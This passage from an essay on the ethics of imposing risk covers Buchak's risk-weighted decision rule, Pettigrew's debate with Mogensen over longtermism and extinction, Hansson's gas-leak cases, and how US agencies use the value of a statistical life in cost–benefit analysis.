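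The same problem may explain two conflicting results about sacrificing one person. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), Hammerton and colleagues asked participants to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person out of 100 and an independent 1 in 100 risk of death for each of them. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 participants accepted the certain death. If everyone is equally likely to be the victim, each person's risk is the same in both options, but the certain death rules out several people dying. When Keller and Sarin repeated the test, however, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks. Anyone who pictured a particular person being sacrificed would have had reason to think the independent risks fairer.

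Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023) later tested the two concerns separately in *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*. They asked 146 students and recent graduates in Rotterdam to choose between risks to the lifespans of two groups. Some questions were like the choice between tossing for the faulty tank and giving it to Ben. In one example, exactly one group would lose ten years of life, and participants could let chance decide which group or settle it in advance. About 84% mostly preferred to leave it to chance. Other questions were like the choice between the toss and the shared supply, because each group's risk was the same in both options and only the chance of losing years together differed. Participants split almost evenly on these, with 52% mostly preferring that the groups not lose years together.

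Attema and colleagues also report that other studies conflict on this last question. Most of Keller and Sarin's students would try to rescue the miners in two mines, with an even chance of losing them all, rather than save everyone in one mine chosen at random. In a representative Spanish sample, Ignacio Abásolo and Aki Tsuchiya found that people were more averse to risk for society as a whole than to unequal results when health was at stake, and the reverse when income was. So there is good evidence that people want equal chances, but not that they have the special aversion to large accidents that a regulator with a steep FN-line attributes to them.

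## Risk-weighted consequentialism

A regulator who draws a steep FN-line is cautious about large accidents because she counts their badness as more than proportional to the number of deaths. She could instead give the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities, without changing how bad she counts each outcome. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known rule for doing this. Her rule still obeys the derivation principle, so applying it to Hansson's cases is a good test of whether his objections apply only to expected value.

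### The Allais choices

The case for Buchak's rule starts from the pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets at random. She chooses between gambles A and B, and separately between C and D. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, gives these prizes:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
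| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1M | $5M | $0 |
| B | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| C | $0 | $5M | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1M | $1M |

People tend to choose B over A because B makes them rich for certain. They also tend to choose C over D because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the bigger prize.

No set of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. If $0 has a utility of 0, choosing B requires 0.11 × u($1M) to be more than 0.10 × u($5M), and choosing C requires it to be less. The two pairs differ only in what tickets 1–89 pay, and within each pair those tickets pay the same whichever gamble she picks. The independence axiom therefore implies that those tickets shouldn't affect her choice.

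Defenders of expected utility can say that people who choose this way are mistaken. They can also count regret as part of the outcome, since winning nothing feels worse to someone who has just passed up a guaranteed million. Buchak thinks the choices can be rational even if regret plays no part in them.

### Buchak's rule

For a gamble with two outcomes, the rule is

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

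where p is the probability of the better outcome. The agent starts from what she is sure to get at least, then adds the possible improvement, weighted by her *risk function* r. This function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

With r(p) = p², the agent is "risk-avoidant". A gamble with a 0.99 chance of 100 and a 0.01 chance of −1,000 has an expected value of 89, but she values it at −1,000 + 0.9801 × 1,100, or about 78. This is the average result she would get if she played the gamble twice and had to keep the worse result, since both plays come out well with probability p².

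If there are more than two outcomes, she climbs from the worst to the best and weights each step by r of the probability of getting at least that far. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, gives the example of a job at a start-up that has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The worker is sure of at least 1. She has an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of 2 more on top of that, and a 1% chance of a final 1. With r(p) = p², the job is worth

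1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 3.10.

The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser would leave a dull job with a guaranteed utility of 4 to join it, while the risk-avoidant worker would stay. A "risk-inclined" worker whose risk function is the square root of p would value the start-up at 4.88.

The rule permits both Allais choices, B over A and C over D. Suppose $1M has a utility of 1 and $5M a utility of 2. With r(p) = p², gamble A has a value of 0.9901 and B a value of 1, while C has a value of 0.02 and D a value of 0.0121. The utilitarian who took the square root of total welfare can't make both choices, because her caution comes entirely from her utility function.

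Buchak considers a wide range of risk functions rational, including r(p) = p. She thinks a somewhat narrower range is *reasonable*. Somebody who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but she gives too much weight to the worst case. John Quiggin published a rule with the same mathematical form in 1982, but he interpreted the weights as optimism or pessimism about the probabilities. For Buchak, they measure how someone trades good possibilities against bad ones when she has the probabilities right.

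Consequentialists can adopt the risk-weighted rule without changing their view of what is good. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that consequentialism supplies only the ends of moral action and leaves open how to pursue them under uncertainty. If he is right, consequentialism doesn't require maximising expected value.

### Whose attitude to risk counts?

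Suppose all 1,000 people in a town are risk-avoidant, with r(p) = p². An official can give each of them a separate gamble with an even chance of winning 2.5 units of wellbeing or losing 1. Each person values the gamble at −1 + 0.25 × 3.5 = −0.125 and would turn it down.

The official cares about total wellbeing and is exactly as cautious as the townspeople. If the gambles are independent, the total has an expected value of 750 and a standard deviation of about 55. It will be negative only if fewer than 286 people win, which is practically impossible. Applying the same p² to the total, she values the gambles at about 719, so she would make everyone take a gamble that nobody wants.

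If a single coin toss decided the outcome for everyone in the town, the total would be either 2,500 or −1,000. She would value this gamble at −125 and agree with the townspeople. Her verdict therefore depends on whether people win and lose together, even though each person's prospect is the same either way.

The disagreement would also go away if the winners could share their gains, since everybody would gladly take a thousandth of the total. It persists for things that people can't share, such as being alive. An official who maximised expected total wellbeing would also impose the independent gambles, so maximising expected value doesn't avoid the problem.

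Whether the official violates ex ante Pareto depends on whether a person's attitude to risk helps determine how good a prospect is for that person. If it does, the gamble is bad for everyone and the official violates the principle. If it is only a personal style of pursuing one's own good, the gamble could still be good for each person, with an expected gain of 0.75, even though each would refuse it.

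### Swapping prizes

The same conflict can arise when the total can't change at all, and then we can't side with the official on the grounds that the total gain is so large. Mogensen gives an example with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both make the Allais choices.

| Policy | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched | Afryea $1M, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1M, Beom-seok $5M | Afryea $1M, Beom-seok $0 |
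| Swapped | Afryea $1M, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5M, Beom-seok $1M | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1M |

Both prefer the matched policy, which gives Afryea gamble B instead of A and Beom-seok gamble C instead of D. But whichever ticket comes up, the two policies pay the same prizes and differ at most in who gets which. If money does each of them equal good, an impartial consequentialist has no reason to prefer either policy. If the swapped policy paid each of them an extra dollar, it would have the better outcome on every ticket, but both would still prefer the matched one.

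Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, proves that this problem affects any theory that lets individuals violate independence in the way Allais described. If it doesn't matter who gets which benefit, no such theory can both always follow unanimous preferences and always rank one policy above another when its outcome is better in every possible case.

Simon Blessenohl reached a similar result in 2020 for people who merely differ in their attitudes to risk. Pettigrew gives the example of Ann, who maximises expected utility, and Bob, who is slightly cautious, with r(p) = p^1.4. One of them will take a gamble on a coin toss that gives 12 units on heads and −8 on tails. Bob gets 0 for certain if Ann takes the gamble, and Ann gets 1 for certain if Bob takes it. Ann values the gamble at 2, so she prefers it to her certain 1, while Bob values it at about −0.42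 and prefers his certain 0. Both therefore want Ann to take the gamble, but their combined total is 1 unit higher if Bob takes it, however the coin lands.

Pettigrew concludes that this doesn't count against risk weighting, because any plausible rule applied to total utility would give Bob the gamble. He is right that the rule isn't to blame. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) proposes a way out of Blessenohl's dilemma by considering the complaints people could make about a choice. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, would rather deny that a person's preferences about risk reflect what is in her interest. That solves the problem for consequentialists, but it removes one of the main reasons to defer to those preferences.

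### Choosing for other people

*Taking risks on behalf of another*, by Johanna Thoma, asks whether people who choose for others may use any rational attitude to risk, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to the people they are choosing for. Under Buchak's *Risk Principle*, we should use the person's own attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should choose as if they had the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable.

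Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice will do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. Buchak thinks the acquaintance could reasonably choose either treatment for himself, but that we should give him ice if we don't know which he would choose. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, we should use heat.

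Buchak explains the default by what we could say to him afterwards. If he ends up in intense pain, "it might have been a spasm" sounds irresponsible. If the ice does nothing, "it might have been a pulled muscle" is a decent answer. A bad result needs a stronger justification than a good one, but missing out on something better always needs some justification, so the default isn't maximin. According to Mogensen, Buchak places the limit of reasonable caution at roughly five times as much concern for the worse half of the possibilities as for the better half, which makes r(0.5) about 1/6.

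Pettigrew thinks the default is too strict. Under Buchak's principle, we would have to treat the acquaintance as that cautious even if there were only a one in a million chance that he was. Pettigrew would instead average the attitudes to risk that the affected people have or might have, giving extra weight to the cautious ones, but only if the choice could harm somebody. His example is a climbing party roped together below a dangerous section. The leader can't consult the other climbers, but she knows three of the eight would want to turn back, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

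Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that many people will share this judgment, but they think a duty not to impose significant risks of harm on people without their consent explains it better. Such a duty would also explain, without a theory of risk functions, why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know how cautious he is in general. Their explanation seems better to me than Pettigrew's. It is also much closer to Hansson's view, since it relies on consent rather than on a more cautious way of adding up outcomes.

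### Risk aversion and human extinction

Pettigrew applies risk weighting to *longtermism*, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and that it goes well. Longtermists usually argue that reducing the risk of extinction has enormous expected value. Pettigrew tests this argument with a simple model of four possible futures, whose value is measured in years of extremely happy human life.

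| Future | Value | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or short and happy | 10¹¹ | The remainder, about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation can lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which raises the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so the donation has an expected value of about a billion happy years.

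Now let r(p) = p^1.5. Someone this cautious values an even chance of 100 units or nothing the same as about 35 units for certain. The happy future, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million. The miserable future, with a probability of 1 in 10 million, gets a weight of about 15 in 100 million. Because the miserable future has about five times the weight of the happy one, making both slightly likelier is a change for the worse. On these figures, the rule favours a donation that makes a peaceful extinction likelier.

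Pettigrew argues that this holds even for people who aren't cautious themselves, because they should use the attitudes to risk of everyone they might affect, many of whom will be cautious. He doesn't endorse extinction. He expects many readers to think the result refutes the longtermists' theory of value or their consequentialism, and he leaves open what to conclude. With this risk function, the result no longer holds if art, knowledge and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good.

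Mogensen objects that respect for other people's attitudes to risk doesn't support Pettigrew's calculation. To respect Afryea and Beom-seok, we should choose the matched policy, which both of them prefer. That means weighting each person's prospect for risk and then combining the results. Pettigrew instead combines everyone's wellbeing and then weights the total for risk, which gives no reason to choose the policy they want.

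Pettigrew replies that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to other people. Consequentialism settles the values of outcomes but not the risk function, so those people's attitudes can determine it. Mogensen answers that if promoting the good is the only source of moral reasons, a consequentialist has no moral reason to prefer those people's risk function to any other. A duty to use it would have to come from respect for persons, and it is hard to see why that respect would not also require giving them the policy they both want.

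However, Mogensen's own method doesn't extend to extinction. Someone who exists in only some of the possible futures has no level of wellbeing in the others, so she has no overall prospect to evaluate. Mogensen considers evaluating people's prospects separately for each possible population and then weighting the risk across populations. Under this approach, merely adding a person whose life is worth living to one possible future lowers an option's score from 6.67 to 4.56 in his example. He concludes that respect for attitudes to risk may give us little guidance about the distant future.

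Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that our choices can affect how cautious future people will be. Suppose a couple can have a child now, who will face great risks and grow up cautious, or a different child later, who will have a safe life and grow up bold. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk favours having had the other, so the couple should have chosen differently.

Their more practical objection is that extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. Shifting probability from the miserable future to the happy one is better than shifting the same amount to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. People are also very unlikely to voluntarily stop having children, and violent ways of causing extinction could make a miserable future more likely. These are good reasons to reject the practical conclusion, but they don't show that a cautious consequentialist should want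 to reduce the risk of extinction if nothing else about the future would change.

### Staged choices and background risk

Someone who makes the Allais choices may pay to avoid information. Suppose she prefers gamble B, which pays $1M for certain, and somebody offers to tell her before she commits whether her ticket is between 1 and 89. If it is, A and B both pay $1M. If it isn't, A gives a 10 in 11 chance of $5M, which she values at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for B, so she would switch to A. Accepting the offer therefore gives her the same prospect as choosing A now, which she values at 0.9901. Since this is less than 1, she would rather keep B without hearing the answer, and would pay a little to do so.

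She could resolve to stick with B whatever she hears, but if she learns that her ticket is above 89, keeping that resolution means taking an option she now considers worse. Buchak has defended avoiding information on the ground that it may mislead. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer with a case in which nothing can mislead anyone. A civilisation on another planet has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia worth 100 and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia worth −100. With r(p) = p², this prospect is worth −2, so a decision-maker would rather prevent the civilisation from arising, which is worth 0. But by the same rule, an even chance of being able to prevent it is worth −15.5, which is much worse than having no chance to prevent it.

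Another objection concerns what counts as an outcome. A million dollars isn't a complete outcome, because the winner's life may still go well or badly in many other ways. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) argues that Buchak's rule has to take these other possibilities into account, although the examples that make it attractive leave them out. The paper finds that her model is risk-seeking rather than risk-averse on one natural way of describing the Allais gambles in full.

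Background risk can remove the preference for the certain million, because it makes the winner's life as a whole uncertain whichever gamble she takes. Suppose the prizes still have utilities of 1 and 2, but luck in the rest of her life adds or subtracts an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 10. With r(p) = p², gamble A is now better than B by about 0.087, almost the same as its lead of 0.09 in expected utility.

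The official in the town has the same problem. She values a single gamble at −0.125 on its own, but at about 0.73 when it is added to 999 independent gambles already under way. A consequentialist who cares about the total value of the world has far more background uncertainty than the official, so her decisions about small, independent risks will usually be close to those of someone who maximises expected value. Her caution matters most for choices that could change the whole future, which is why it has such large effects in Pettigrew's model.

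### The gas leak again

Every version of the rule yields the same verdict on Hansson's original gas leak, so these difficulties don't affect it. If the neighbours' fates are independent, the chances are as follows.

| Number of deaths | If the repairman goes in | If the gas is released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 0.0045% |
| At most 1 | 100% | 0.05% |
| At most 10 | 100% | 58% |

For any given number of deaths, sending him in is at least as likely as releasing the gas to keep deaths at or below that number, and for some numbers it is more likely. This means that sending him in *stochastically dominates* releasing the gas. A risk function that rises with probability can't reverse this advantage, so agents who care only about the number of deaths should all send him in, whether they are cautious, reckless or maximise expected value.

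In Hansson's later version, where a hundred people each face a risk of 0.01, neither option dominates. Spreading the danger has a 37% chance of killing nobody, against 10% for sending the repairman in, but it could kill several people. With the risk-avoidant function r(p) = p², sending him in is as bad as 0.99 certain deaths and spreading the danger is as bad as 1.52. Sending him in is also better under every other risk-avoidant function. With the risk-inclined function r(p) = √p, the figures are 0.68 and 0.59, so spreading the danger is better. A consequentialist who uses Buchak's rule can therefore favour spreading the danger, as Hansson wants to allow, only by being less cautious than someone who maximises expected value.

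The rule can support his caution about disasters, but only with a suitable risk function. He compares a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death with a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths. Using p² roughly doubles the weight of both dangers, so their order doesn't change. A function that gives a disaster of probability q a weight of q^0.8 ranks the danger to the fifty as worse, at 0.0050 against 0.0040. But that function is risk-avoidant, so with it the rule also favors sending the repairman in.

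Applying the rule to each person's own prospects doesn't help the repairman either. With r(p) = p², his 0.9 risk of death counts as a loss of 0.99 of a life, and a 0.01 risk counts as a loss of 0.0199. A hundred people at that lower risk lose 1.99 between them, about twice his loss. Someone who wants to spread danger needs a rule that gives large risks more weight, relative to their size, than small ones. Ex ante prioritarianism does this, but the risk-averse rule gives small risks more weight relative to their size.

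The rule depends only on the number of deaths and their probabilities. Like every such method, it ignores whether the repairman agreed to go in, and it can't favour spreading the danger when exactly one person will die whatever happens.

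## The value of a statistical life in cost–benefit analysis

A regulator can work out which of two plants is safer by counting expected deaths, but can't use that count alone to decide how much to spend on making either safer. Governments have dealt with that question by extending expected value to money. In 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered US federal agencies to choose the rules that maximise net benefits to society, and later presidents reaffirmed the principle. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, points out that agencies can't know the results of a rule beforehand, so the White House office that reviews regulations tells them to consider *expected* net benefits. Executive Order 12866, which Bill Clinton signed in 1993, requires a formal analysis of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more.

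Agencies assign each expected death a dollar value, the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), so that they can count deaths in the same sum as compliance costs.

### Where the figure comes from

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains how the value of a statistical life is derived on its web page *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

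VSL = payment per person ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million

The $10 million in the example is a rate, not a sum that anyone has offered or a prediction of what someone would pay to escape certain death. Similarly, a driver can reach 60 miles an hour without driving for an hour. In 2010 EPA proposed replacing the name with "value of mortality risk" and quoting it per one-in-a-million reduction, which would be $10 here, but the old name is still in common use.

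Most real estimates come from wages. Economists collect data on workers' pay and on death rates in their jobs, and estimate an equation such as

wage = a + b × risk of death + effects of education, experience, region and so on.

The coefficient b is the extra pay that goes with extra danger among otherwise similar workers. If workers with an additional 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death earn $1,000 a year more, the VSL is $10 million.

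It is hard to ensure that the workers are otherwise similar. Dangerous jobs are often dirty or remote as well, so some of the extra pay may compensate for that. Workers with better prospects can get jobs that are both safer and better paid, which lowers the estimate. Workers may also misjudge the danger, and those who take dangerous jobs probably mind danger less than most people do.

Surveys avoid these problems by asking people what they would pay for, say, a safer road. But the payments are hypothetical, and most people have trouble judging tiny probabilities. If someone would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and also $50 to remove a 5 in 100,000 risk, the first answer implies a VSL of $5 million and the second implies $1 million.

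EPA (2024) recommends a central value of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. This is the mean of a curve fitted to 26 estimates ranging from $1.3 million to $30.2 million, 21 of them from wages and five from surveys. One wage study from 1985 supplies both a $2.0 million estimate and an $8.7 million one. The studies date from 1974 to 1991, and EPA concedes that the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error. Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2023), in *Revisiting EPA's VSL*, conclude that newer research is rich enough to support a revision. But a revision that picks the "best" estimates from the literature could be biased, a problem the economist W. Kip Viscusi examines in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*. He considers the VSL the most important single economic parameter in evaluating government regulations.

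Other agencies use different values. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives $14.2 million for a 2025 base year. Its value for 2022 is $12.5 million, so DOT values preventing a road death about 17% more than EPA values preventing a death from pollution. The Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled its value for children in 2024, but according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, it returned to a single value for all ages in February 2026. EPA uses one value regardless of a person's age, health or income.

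### One rule, worked through

In 2024 the EPA lowered its limit on the annual average concentration of fine particles (PM2.5) in the air from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. These particles are small enough to get deep into the lungs. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, by economists at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, quotes the agency's headline results for 2032: up to 4,500 early deaths avoided, up to $46 billion in net benefits, and as much as $77 in benefits for every dollar of cost. These figures are enough to reconstruct most of the calculation.

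1. **Deaths avoided.** EPA models how far pollution will fall and who breathes the cleaner air, then uses epidemiological studies to estimate the effect on death rates. The high estimate is 4,500.
2. **Value per death.** At $10.7 million each, 4,500 deaths come to about $48 billion.
3. **Discounting.** Some of these deaths would have come years after the exposure, and analysts count later benefits for less. At a discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years counts as B ÷ (1 + r)^t. A death avoided after 30 years counts as $4.4 million at 3%, but only $1.4 million at 7%.
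4. **Costs.** Net benefits of $46 billion and a ratio of 77 to 1 imply benefits of about $46.6 billion and costs of about $0.6 billion.
5. **Net benefit.** Subtracting the costs gives back the $46 billion.

The benefits come to about $10.4 million per death avoided, close to the standard value. The comparison is rough because the total also includes illness and lost workdays, is in 2017 dollars, and accounts for people valuing safety more as their incomes grow.

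This rule would pass with almost any VSL, because it breaks even at about $134,000 per avoided death. At the lowest of EPA's 26 estimates, $1.34 million, the avoided deaths are worth $6 billion, ten times the rule's cost. This comparison had no legal role in setting the standard, however, because the Clean Air Act forbids EPA to consider costs when it sets one. *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026) cites a Harvard tracker for the news that a federal appeals court upheld the standard in June 2026.

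### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the method for these analyses in Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, it told agencies to discount at 3% and 7%. A revision in November 2023 lowered the main rate to 2%, at which a death avoided 30 years from now counts as $5.9 million. The revision also allowed agencies to give more weight to benefits for poorer people. PolicyRisk's *OMB Circular A-4* (2026) describes this change but wrongly treats the revision as still in force.

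In Executive Order 14192 of 31 January 2025, the White House (2025) told OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the earlier version. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* confirms that OMB did so in February. The revision had by then applied to proposed rules for less than a year. In April, OMB's director also restored the 1992 version of a companion circular on discount rates for federal programmes (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

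OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) still tells agencies to limit regulations, where the law allows, to those that provide net benefits. But a White House memorandum of October 2025 gave agencies more room when they repeal rules. According to Morgan Lewis' *Speeding Up Deregulation* (2025), a law firm's summary, qualitative factors such as private liberty and market freedom can also justify a repeal. Hansson would presumably welcome the admission that dollar values omit something, but want agencies to consider the liberty of people whom a repeal exposes to danger as well.

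EPA made a larger change in January 2026, when it announced in its analysis of a rule on gas-burning turbines that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" until it had enough confidence in the modelling (EPA, 2026). It will still report the tons of pollution. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the new language would appear in the analyses for all proposals from the agency's air office.

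The turbine rule illustrates the result. The 2024 proposal came with EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024), but the final rule has only an "economic impact analysis". In it, EPA estimates the rule's net savings at $34 million to $87 million with a 3% discount rate, and at $6 million to $27 million with 7%. At EPA's VSL, the first range is equivalent to preventing about three to eight deaths, but EPA doesn't estimate how many deaths the rule will cause or prevent. The number may be close to zero, since EPA projects only a small fall in nitrogen oxides by 2032. The savings estimates also cover unequal periods, because EPA counts 30 years of fuel savings for each efficient turbine but the running costs of pollution controls only up to 2032.

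EPA mainly argues that single dollar figures gave the public a false sense of precision. The agency has a fair point about one shortcut, multiplying each ton of pollution by a national average benefit, since the harm a ton does depends on where people live. But uncertainty of this kind is a reason to publish a range. Resources for the Future replies that EPA had published ranges for decades, and that the turbine analysis gives the uncertainty in its *costs* only a few lines. Expected value is designed for quantities that nobody knows exactly. An agency that subtracts costs from benefits but leaves out an uncertain benefit in effect values it at zero, a figure almost none of the evidence supports.

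The omission matters much more for other rules. EPA (2016) found that lower mortality risk made up more than 80% of the monetised benefits for some kinds of regulation. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that repealing the standards for cars and power plants will eliminate about $780 billion in air-quality benefits, on top of the lost climate benefits.

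### Could the winners pay the losers?

A rule with positive net benefits usually still makes some people worse off. The traditional defence is the *compensation test*, or Kaldor–Hicks criterion. If the total gains exceed the total losses, the winners could in principle pay the losers enough to leave everyone better off, though the test doesn't require them to do so.

The earlier example based on Hansson's polluting factory passes the test easily, because the total gain is twice the expected harm. The rest of the country could compensate the neighbours in full and keep half the gain, but if it doesn't, the neighbours lose. Sen objected that the test is redundant if the winners pay, because everyone is then better off anyway, and unconvincing if they don't.

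Defenders reply that governments make thousands of decisions, and that people who lose from one will gain from others. This resembles Hansson's idea of a fair exchange of risks, and it is a good argument where gains and losses do even out. It fails for people who lose repeatedly because they live near the factory, the incinerator and the motorway, and the test includes no check for such people.

Broome raised a deeper problem in 1978. If we knew whom a project would kill, no sum would compensate that person, and the project would fail a cost–benefit test. It passes only because nobody knows who will die, and Broome thought this ignorance was a poor basis for the decision. The usual reply is that everyone accepts small risks for money or convenience, but this revives the dispute over whether to judge a project by people's prospects or by what actually happens to them.

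In Hansson's gas leak, the compensation test is hard to apply even to prospects. With a uniform VSL of $10 million, the repairman's 0.9 risk of death counts as $9 million and the neighbours' risks as $100 million, so the test favours sending him in. But the VSL is estimated from small risks, which EPA puts at up to 1 in 1,000 a year. The neighbours' risks are just within that limit, while his is 900 times above it. If we instead ask him what he would *pay* to stay out, he can offer at most everything he has, and the neighbours will outbid him. If we ask what he would *accept* to go in, he may demand more than $100 million or refuse any sum, and then the test favours releasing the gas. The result depends on whether he starts with a right to stay out, and Hansson thinks the calculation can't settle that.

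### Other people's prices

Wage studies estimate the VSL from workers who agree to take dangerous jobs and receive extra pay for them. An agency that applies this VSL to people living near a factory is using it for people who have neither agreed to the risk nor been paid to bear it. EPA notes that risks at work are generally more voluntary than environmental ones. Studies suggest that voluntariness and control affect how people value safety, but they disagree about how much and in which direction, so EPA makes no adjustment.

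Morgan-Knapp imagines pollution that gives each of a million people a 1 in 500,000 chance of a fatal cancer. At EPA's VSL, the two expected deaths come to $21.4 million, or $21.40 per person. If everyone shares equally in the polluting industry's benefits, and each share is worth more than that, he thinks nobody could reasonably refuse. His objection concerns people who can expect to lose overall, as he would if gas companies started fracking near his home. Like Hansson, he finds that banning every activity with likely losers would forbid too much, and he considers judging whole systems of risk-taking instead. The 2013 version of Hansson's criterion, which he quotes, also requires that the exposed person have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in her position could have without losing the benefits, but a VSL can't measure that influence.

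The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling made the best-known case against the method in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that the VSL prices a *risk*, but agencies use it as if it priced the resulting deaths. They also object that discounting shrinks harm to future people, that adding up dollars hides who suffers, and that the technical form makes moral choices look like neutral facts. The Center for Progressive Reform's *As the VSL Turns…* makes this last objection about EPA's debates over the figure. With Rachel Massey, Ackerman and Heinzerling also argued that cost–benefit analysis would have counted against some of the great successes of regulation, such as the early steps to take lead out of petrol. The lead example also counts in the method's favour, because an EPA cost–benefit analysis in 1985 strongly supported removing most of the remaining lead.

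Their first objection is weaker than it sounds. Every safety budget runs out somewhere, so an agency that refuses to name a price still ends up with one, and it may pay $50 million to prevent one death while leaving another that it could have prevented for $100,000. Viscusi likes to point out that the VSL usually favours protection. In the early 1980s, the Reagan White House blocked a rule on labelling dangerous chemicals at work, after an analysis that valued deaths mostly by lost earnings. By his account, using the VSL instead raised the benefits about tenfold, and the rule went ahead. (Companies that do similar sums have had a much worse reception from juries.)

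Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, defends the VSL by appeal to people's own choices. If people would pay only $100 to remove a risk, and the government makes them pay $300, they are worse off by their own standards. He also thinks using these numbers protects the public from panics, since people tend to overestimate vivid dangers and overlook dull ones.

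Sunstein acknowledges that the argument about choice works best in what he calls easy cases, where the people protected also bear the cost. A drinking water rule that raises everyone's bills is roughly such a case. When a factory's owners pay to protect its neighbours, the neighbours gain even if they would never have paid for the protection themselves. Hansson's complaints are almost entirely about cases like the factory, so someone can accept Sunstein's defence in the water case and still agree with Hansson about the factory.

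### Weighing welfare instead of dollars

People's willingness to pay depends on their wealth. In *The social value of mortality risk reduction* (2014), Matthew Adler, James Hammitt and Nicolas Treich compared the VSL method with *social welfare functions*, which convert each person's situation into wellbeing before adding anything up. They showed that these functions can rank safety measures differently from the VSL, particularly in how the rankings respond to wealth.

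Suppose Clara has $9 million to live on for the rest of her life and Dora has $1 million. Let wellbeing be √w, where w is that sum in millions of dollars, so that Clara has 3 and Dora has 1, and let death count as 0. Cutting a woman's risk of death by a small amount q raises her expected wellbeing by q × √w, and a small payment m lowers it by m ÷ (2√w). The two are equal when m ÷ q = 2w, so Clara's own VSL is $18 million and Dora's is $2 million. Each rule below cuts one woman's risk by 1 in 10,000.

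| Rule | Net benefit at each woman's own VSL | Net benefit at a uniform $10 million | Total wellbeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dora is safer, Dora pays $500 | −$300 | +$500 | Falls |
| Dora is safer, Clara pays $500 | −$300 | +$500 | Rises |
| Clara is safer, Dora pays $900 | +$900 | +$100 | Falls |

In the first row, using the uniform figure makes Dora spend $500 on safety that is worth only $200 to her, which is Sunstein's objection to overriding people's choices. The second row supports Ackerman and Heinzerling's worry about distribution, because valuing Dora's safety at what she would pay blocks a rule that helps her and does Clara little harm. In the third row, a rule that charges a poor woman to protect a rich one passes under both dollar methods. Only the welfare calculation includes both how much safety matters to each woman and how much the money does.

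It still values Clara's safety three times as much as Dora's, because Clara has more wellbeing to lose by dying. Many people will find that offensive. An ex ante prioritarian can avoid this result by taking the logarithm of each woman's expected wellbeing. Equal cuts in risk then count equally for both women, and a dollar to Dora counts nine times as much as a dollar to Clara. The verdicts on the three rules stay the same.

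The result depends heavily on the choice of function. With the square root, a dollar matters three times as much to Dora as to Clara. With the formula suggested in the 2023 version of Circular A-4, it would matter about 22 times as much. Many economists would rather leave distribution to the tax system, which can move money to poor people more cheaply than safety rules can. That is good advice for a government that makes the transfers, but an agency writing a rule on air pollution can't assume that Congress will.

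Welfare weights also leave out who created the danger. The second rule gets the same score whether Dora's risk comes from Clara's factory or from natural radon, although Clara's duty to pay seems much stronger if her factory is the source.

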